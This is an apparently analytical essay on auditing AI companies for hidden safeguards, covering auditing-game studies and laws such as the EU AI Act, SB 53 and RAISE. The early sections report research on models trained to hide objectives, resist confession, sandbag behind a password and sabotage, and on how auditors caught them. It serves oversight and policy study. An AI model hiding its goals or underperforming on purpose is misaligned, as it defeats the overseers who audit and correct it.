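In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue whatever tended to be rewarded by the programs that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing this. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

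Only one team worked without inside access, and it may have failed for other reasons. The training data also contained strong clues, so the game favoured teams that could search the data.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which it could run many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. It often stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internal signals and searching its training data were key to these successes. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each test model, uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours. A commenter on the post noticed that the agents had missed "research sandbagging", or deliberately poor work on research, which is the behaviour most like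 Fable's hidden safeguard.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a much larger set of models, 56 in all. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and implanted each one by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

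With only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many plain-text openings for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal signals helped less. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to make models more honest, produced false confessions that the investigator wasted time following up.

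Sheshadri and colleagues class their best tools as black-box, but outsiders often can't use them. The tools need control over the format of the conversation or the first words of the reply, which many commercial APIs don't offer. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through chat, and none of the internal tools helped. On two of the models, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it used a tool that made the model write the user's next message. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator tried claiming to work at various laboratories and compared the answers.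 This worked because training had left traces of the behaviour in the weights. The same method can't uncover a list of restricted customers that a company keeps in a separate database.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

A game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners comes closest to the problem of silent weakening. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points. A second team had to find those two models. It had the weights and a weaker model that it knew to be honest, but not the password.

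After 160 hours, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one underperformer and accused all three honest models. The first team had trained its underperformers to imitate a weaker model's real answers, so their mistakes looked natural. It had also given the honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion. Readings of internal signals picked out one underperformer on many tests, but the honest models' odd habits also caused false alarms.

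The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore an underperformer's full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The team ended with two correct answers out of five.

Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such audits fail. The other team was also trying hard to deceive the auditors, which an ordinary company may not do. The results look much better when nobody hides the behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones.

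In all these games, the behaviour is in the weights. Of the three methods Anthropic listed for Fable, prompt modification and steering vectors do not change the weights. An auditor could study Fable's weights at length and miss such a safeguard, while an engineer who could read the serving system's settings might find it quickly. Inside access therefore has to include the layer where the company applies the rule.

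### Evidence that only looks relevant

Auditors can also misuse the evidence they get. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write ten audit reports on each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, using a different package of evidence for each report. Some packages contained extracts from the passage, and others contained readings of another small model's internal signals, with labels such as "transparency". Reviewers scored 240 of the 600 reports from 1 to 5.

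| Evidence supplied | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with internal readings looked more thorough than reports with extracts, citing about ten pieces of evidence each compared with about four, but they were less closely tied to the text. The most worrying result is in the last row, where 39 of the 60 reports that relied on readings from the wrong passage were still largely correct because the model could read the right passage itself. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A regulator who checked the conclusions but not the citations would probably have accepted most of them.

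Yoo tested only one small model as the auditor, and didn't test whether people would make the same mistake. The task also suited extracts, since the answer was always in the passage. An audit of a hidden refusal has no such passage, so internal readings might add more there, and errors in them would be harder to catch. Other audits can easily copy Yoo's control by giving the auditor some evidence from the wrong model and checking whether the report changes.

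### Logs, people and proofs

For a safeguard like Fable's, the most useful evidence may be quite ordinary company records.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which safeguard acted on which requests, and how often | Why the company wanted it, and anything the system didn't record | The people who run the logging system |
| Staff interviews | Who made a decision and why, and whether staff follow the written policy | How often the rule affects users | The staff, and the company if it chooses whom the auditor meets |
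| Whistleblowers | That a rule exists which no auditor knew to ask about | Whether it is typical, or still in force | The whistleblower, until somebody confirms the documents |
| Cryptographic proof | Which model produced a particular answer | What the company trained that model to do | The designers of the proof or the maker of the chip |

Logs remove the sampling problem. In the earlier example, Fable's safeguard acted on 30,000 requests out of 100 million. An auditor with the logs can read 400 of the 30,000, picked at random, and estimate to within about five percentage points what share came from students or safety researchers instead of competitors. She would have to collect her sample soon after the requests were made, because Anthropic promised to keep this traffic for only 30 days. She would also need rules to protect the users whose requests she reads.

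A company could alter its logs before the auditor arrives, but a hash chain makes this hard. If *e*ᵢ is the newest entry, the system computes a short fingerprint

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so a company that gives the latest one to an outsider each night can't quietly rewrite last week. The chain can't reveal an event that the system never recorded. To check for gaps, the auditor can send requests from accounts the company doesn't know about and then look for them in the log.

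Auditors can't learn why a rule exists from logs or model weights alone. If a filter stops every question that mentions a child's weight, the engineer who set it up may remember that it was a crude fix for some other problem. Documents are a poor substitute for asking her. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors with restricted access to a company's procedures can assess only what a policy is meant to do, not whether it works. But staff may be afraid to speak, especially with a company lawyer in the room. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of auditing, rewards for people who reveal undeclared computing power. Some laws also protect employees who report dangers. Even so, auditors can't rely on someone coming forward when they plan an inspection.

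Cryptography could let each customer check the answers she receives. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights in advance. It then attaches a proof to each answer that it ran the model's calculation, including any random choices, on those weights and the full text the model received. With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer can check this without seeing the weights.

Such a proof has to cover everything that Anthropic's three methods change. Prompt modification changes *x*, fine-tuning changes *W*, and a steering vector changes *f*. If the company proves only which weights it used, it can still add an instruction to the prompt. If it fixes all three and gives every customer the same public fingerprint, it can't secretly serve one of them a weaker model, something that tests from other accounts couldn't rule out. The customer would also need the system prompt, or at least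 its fingerprint, to confirm that nobody added anything to *x*.

These proofs take far more computation than the answers themselves, so they are not yet practical for the largest models. Hardware attestation takes much less. The company runs the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights inside and signs it with a built-in key. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the key. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to protect both the tester's questions and the company's model, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

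Even if a company proved that all its customers get the same weights, that wouldn't show the model is unrestricted, because those weights could still contain a trained refusal to state a dose.

### Who does the auditing

Outside auditing of AI companies was mostly weak in 2026. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only an ordinary user's access. A few government institutes and private groups got more, usually under confidential contracts that let the company influence the work's timing, scope and publication. Most assessments covered a model's abilities at a single moment, and few examined the safeguards around it.

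An audit can therefore be accurate and still misleading. An auditor may examine a company's main product and find it well controlled, while a version for one customer has different rules. Or the company may change a filter the week after she leaves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust a result. The last column of the table applies their descriptions of these levels to a rule that the company hasn't mentioned.

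| Level | Typical length and access | Rough cost | Would it find an unmentioned rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of one system and the ability to switch off its blocking classifiers | $300,000 to $600,000 | Probably not, because auditors take most company statements at face value |
| 2 | Months, with samples of logs, staff interviews and the ability to remove every safeguard | $1 million or more | Only if it affects the systems they sample |
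| 3 | Years, with all weights, detailed logs and authority to look anywhere | Several million dollars a year | Probably, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous, with checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Very probably, even if the company tries to deceive them |

They say the first level 1 audits include one by METR, a non-profit evaluator, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested in the methods. They admit that their cost estimates are rough guesses.

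An audit at level 1 could still have been useful for Fable. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in its system card, so an auditor would have known to ask for a version without it. She could then have run the 290 tasks on both versions and published how much worse the answers were with the safeguard.

Auditors also need independence from the companies they examine. The company usually chooses the evaluator and may pay for the work. Brundage and colleagues cite the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They say lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and they want a public body that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires that payment not depend on the result and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. This removes the direct financial reward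 for a favorable result, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This gives a company that has agreed to an audit a reason to open its logs. But the auditing they describe was voluntary at the end of 2025, so a company with an embarrassing rule could avoid requests for access by not hiring an auditor.

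## What do laws require AI companies to write down and disclose?

An AI company can often decide whether to let an auditor in, but several laws now require it to write down and disclose some of its rules. Most of these laws concern disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. One set of American rules covers political bias in software that the government buys. None of them mentions a filter on medicine doses or a hidden limit like the one in Claude Fable 5, so a company has to disclose such a rule only if it falls under a duty created for another reason.

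### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. According to the law firm Kennedys' summary of Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and give necessary information to companies that want to build on the model. The provider must also publish a summary of its training material. The public therefore learns something about what went into a model, but not what the provider trained it to refuse.

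Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how to do this. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). But a company that doesn't sign, as Meta declined to in 2025, must still explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, expects the Code to be the benchmark for these companies too.

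Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office a report on each such model, including a description of how the model should behave. Chan lists the description's four parts: the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues say the model's evaluators should also receive this description. An evaluator can compare the list of refusal topics with what the model actually refuses and ask about any differences.

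The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Chan argues that the required description of a model's behaviour exists to help the AI Office judge how providers handle that risk. On his reading, a company has to include only behaviour that significantly affects that risk. It would have to state whether a ban on helping with chemical weapons also rules out general facts about them, but it could probably leave out a refusal to give a child's dose of paracetamol. Chan reads the duty to rank principles in the same way. OpenAI's Model Spec alone contains more than 800 pairs of principles that might conflict, and he thinks a company needs to settle only the dangerous conflicts.

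The Code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one, but Chan argues that a company must submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model. For example, xAI's prompt for the Grok 4 chatbot included an instruction to take a non-partisan view of loaded political questions, but its prompt for the API did not. The report would not include the pharmacy chain's prompt, because the provider can't foresee what every customer will write. This may be a sensible limit on paperwork, but it could leave the line "Never state a dose" out of the report.

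If the pharmacy chain permits doses and the model still refuses to give them, the chain can use the Code to ask the provider for more information, provided it explains why it needs this to understand the model's limitations. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider that has signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days. Freshfields also notes that the Code only encourages companies to consider publishing their model documentation. According to the European Commission text, providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties if they meet the Act's conditions and the model poses no systemic risk.

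The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model or order its recall. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information.

### What American agencies can ask a seller

The American government has taken a narrower approach. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

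This exception makes the order partly a rule about secrecy. Grok's instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation would seem to break the neutrality principle if xAI had hidden it, but xAI might have had a defence if users could easily read it. The order lets a seller show that it is open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents.

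The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the order into instructions in December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask every seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers.

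If an agency thinks it needs more, it may also ask about:

- system prompts, and training that affects how factual the answers are
- the types of output that filters restrict
- the results of tests for bias, and how the seller ran them
- changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, such as a foreign country or an American state
- classifiers, prompts, filters or extra training that a reseller added to somebody else's model.

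These questions cover more layers than anything in the European Code. An agency that asked all of them would probably learn about both a filter and a confidential prompt in one exchange. But agencies don't have to ask, and the answers go to the agency, not the public. OMB also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

Once a contract contains these terms, an agency can end it if the seller refuses to correct a breach, and under the order the seller must then pay the cost of removing the model. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that agencies "must enforce" the principles when they buy language models. The instructions don't bind national security systems, so they probably wouldn't have applied to much of the military work that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. They expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

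An article in Lawfare criticises OMB for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The first objection is fair, since no outside tester has to confirm a seller's results. The second goes a little too far, because OMB tells agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable. An agency that finds this impracticable can wait, but it must add the terms before extending the contract.

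### Prompts without dates

Neumann and colleagues compared the American and European texts and found that neither requires a company to keep dated versions of its system prompt. The European Code also doesn't require a log of changes or say which prompt changes should lead to new tests. Suppose a company files its prompt on 1 May and an employee adds a sentence to it on 14 May, as one did to Grok's prompt in 2025. The AI Office would still have the old prompt and might not know that it was out of date.

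Chan argues that the prompts a company submits must match the ones in use, so it would have to submit a new version after a change. He suggests that the AI Office compare the submitted prompts with ones outsiders have extracted, and ask how the company prevents unauthorised changes. OMB says in a footnote that agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a seller adds features or components. It is unclear whether one new sentence in a prompt counts as a component. An investigator could not use either measure to determine which prompt was in force at 3:15 on a particular morning.

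A second gap in the American text is that it covers bias tests and system prompts separately and gives no method for testing what a prompt does. Neumann and colleagues infer that its drafters assumed an official could judge a prompt by reading it, but their review of the research found too many contradictory results to support that assumption. An agency could close this gap without waiting for OMB by asking the seller to run its bias tests twice, once with the disclosed prompt and once without it.

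### California and New York

California and New York require AI companies to disclose information to the public, not just to their customers. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

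A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. This is the best record of changes that any of these laws requires, although it covers only the framework.

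Developers also have to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one. Most of the contents are basic, such as the release date and supported languages, but the report must include "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A system card can serve as the report. So if Fable 5 was a frontier model, the law may have required Anthropic's paragraph about its hidden safeguard. It's arguable whether the safeguard counted as a restriction on uses, because it applied to everyone but made answers worse instead of forbidding a use. The law requires a company to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", but lets it put a restriction anywhere in the report, including on page 13.

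Fable was legally a frontier model only if Anthropic used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, and outsiders can't count those operations. A company owes no transparency report for a model below that threshold, however capable the model is. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the legal definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

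SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their framework. A company would violate the law if it wrote that its filter against biological weapons checked every request, while knowing that it had exempted some customers. Falsely claiming that its chatbot answers all questions about paracetamol would not violate SB 53, because the claim isn't about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

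New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it after agreeing on changes with legislators, and in March 2026 signed an amendment that copies much of California's law.

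The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers must describe their framework "in detail" and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that these could include new reporting duties. For example, the office might require dated records of safeguards if it could connect them to the law's purpose of safety and transparency.

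The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can claim up to $1 million per violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York can claim up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, after legislators cut the original maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of yearly revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. In California and New York, the penalties apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A researcher who finds a false statement can report it but can't sue the company under either law.

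### What employees may report

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report internally and send them monthly updates on its response. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

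This would help an engineer who knew that a published framework was untrue, but it helps much less with an ordinary hidden rule. Someone who labels examples for the dose filter probably isn't in the protected group, and the filter creates no catastrophic risk. California's older labour law protects other employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities, but a secret dose filter may be legal. Neither law clearly protects someone who takes documents to a newspaper, which is how the public learned the scale of Facebook's cross-check programme.

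The California Legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, even though AI companies often hire contractors for jobs like labelling. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law offers some protection. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Models that never leave the company

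All the outside tests described so far need a product that somebody can buy or download. If a company uses a model only among its own staff, outsiders cannot test it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that staff may be able to rewrite the system prompt. Employees therefore work under different rules from customers, and the models they use may be able to change the company's code or start training runs.

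The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those built solely for scientific research. But Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report, which includes refusal topics and prompts, is due when the company places the model on the market. Before that, the AI Office mainly has the company's general safety framework, which may contain little about any one model.

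Laws in California and New York explicitly cover AI companies' internal use of their models. Large developers must describe how they manage the risks of this use, review those risks before using a model "extensively" internally (neither law defines the word), and send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the state has to agree to the change. Both states keep the summaries confidential. Kwon and Casper object that regulators don't get the underlying test results and cannot independently verify the summaries.

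Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before testing a drug on people. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand code, data and weights from AI developers. Kwon and Casper warn that even then, officials would first have to know which company to ask, because they have no sign that a model exists if it stays inside the company.

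### When a customer pays for a weaker answer

Consumer law might apply to hidden limits that AI laws don't cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave other laws in force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers an omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It used this principle against AT&T, which sold "unlimited" mobile data but drastically slowed some customers' connections after as little as two gigabytes in a month. The FTC alleged that AT&T had not adequately told customers about the slowdowns, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $60 million. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay a €25 million fine in France for not telling iPhone owners that an update could slow phones with old batteries.

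An AI company that charges for one model and secretly answers with a weaker one would be doing something quite similar. Fable's hidden safeguard is a harder case because Anthropic had disclosed it, although the FTC has long held that accurate details further down may not make up for a misleading headline. Anthropic's promise in the launch post to announce every fallback was also literally true, because the hidden safeguard weakened Fable's own answers instead of switching models. A regulator would have to argue that readers took the promise to cover all safeguards, which seems a reasonable reading.

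European consumers have a more specific right. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a company can change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract gives a valid reason and the company clearly informs the customer. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the customer can usually cancel. These rules fit a filter quietly added mid-subscription better than a limit present from the first day. They don't protect businesses, which probably received many of Fable's weakened answers.

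The customer also has to discover the change before anyone can enforce these rights. AT&T's customers could measure their download speed, but a chatbot user can't compare her answer with the one she should have had. Even if she wins, her compensation may be tiny, like the $1.87 that X had to pay Mekić. A consumer authority acting for many customers would have a better chance of enforcing these rights, and it could demand the company's logs.

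### Reasons for limiting disclosure

According to Neumann and colleagues, companies say they keep prompts confidential to protect business secrets, to prevent attackers from using them to manipulate the model, and to keep safety instructions effective. Lawmakers in California and New York have accepted much of this reasoning and let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

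This is a good compromise because readers at least learn that something is missing. But nobody routinely compares the public version with the original, and only an official who already suspects something is likely to ask for the original.

California's legislators found that releasing reports on incidents and internal risks could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Trump's order directs officials to avoid being too prescriptive, so that sellers can take different approaches.

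Cost and a shortage of auditors also explain some of the gaps. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explains that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits, and New York's legislators also dropped a duty to hire outside auditors. Few auditors could have done this work in 2026, but the California draft had already allowed for that by delaying the audits until 2030.

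### Four hidden rules

Suppose a company secretly adds a filter for some accounts, changes a line in its system prompt, trains its model to refuse a subject, or restricts the model because a government has sent it a private letter. The table shows whether each law would reveal each of these actions.

| Law | Access limit | Prompt change | Trained-in limit | Government letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
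| EU AI Act and Code | To the AI Office, if it matters to systemic risk | The prompt goes to the AI Office, but without a history of changes | To the AI Office, if the company intended it and it matters to systemic risk | No specific duty |
| US purchasing rules | To an agency that asks about filters | To an agency that asks, though perhaps only the first version | Partly, to an agency that asks about training | Only changes made to follow the rules of other governments, such as foreign countries or American states |
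| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | To the public, if it applies generally and the company reports it at release | Unlikely | To the public, if it counts as a general restriction on use | Unlikely, and the company may black out details |
| Consumer law | Afterwards, if it misled customers | Afterwards, if it misled customers | Afterwards, if it misled customers | Only the effect on customers |

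Most of the failures in California and New York come from timing and scope. A limit on selected accounts isn't "generally applicable". A company that adds a filter two months after launch owes a new report only if it has substantially modified the model, and it can argue that a separate classifier leaves the model unchanged. Trained-in limits are a further problem because all of these duties depend on what the company knows. If training accidentally taught a model to refuse questions about vitamin D, a company that hadn't noticed could fill in every form honestly without mentioning it.

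The Digital Services Act requires a platform to tell users when it restricts their posts, but none of these AI laws would require the company to tell the parent that a rule had just changed her answer.

Government orders sent by private letter are the hardest to uncover. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable and Mythos from foreigners, the public found out because Anthropic announced it. Anthropic later trained a stricter classifier to get the order lifted. A federal agency buying Fable that summer could have asked whether Anthropic had changed the model to comply with another government's rules, but OMB's list has no such question about US rules.
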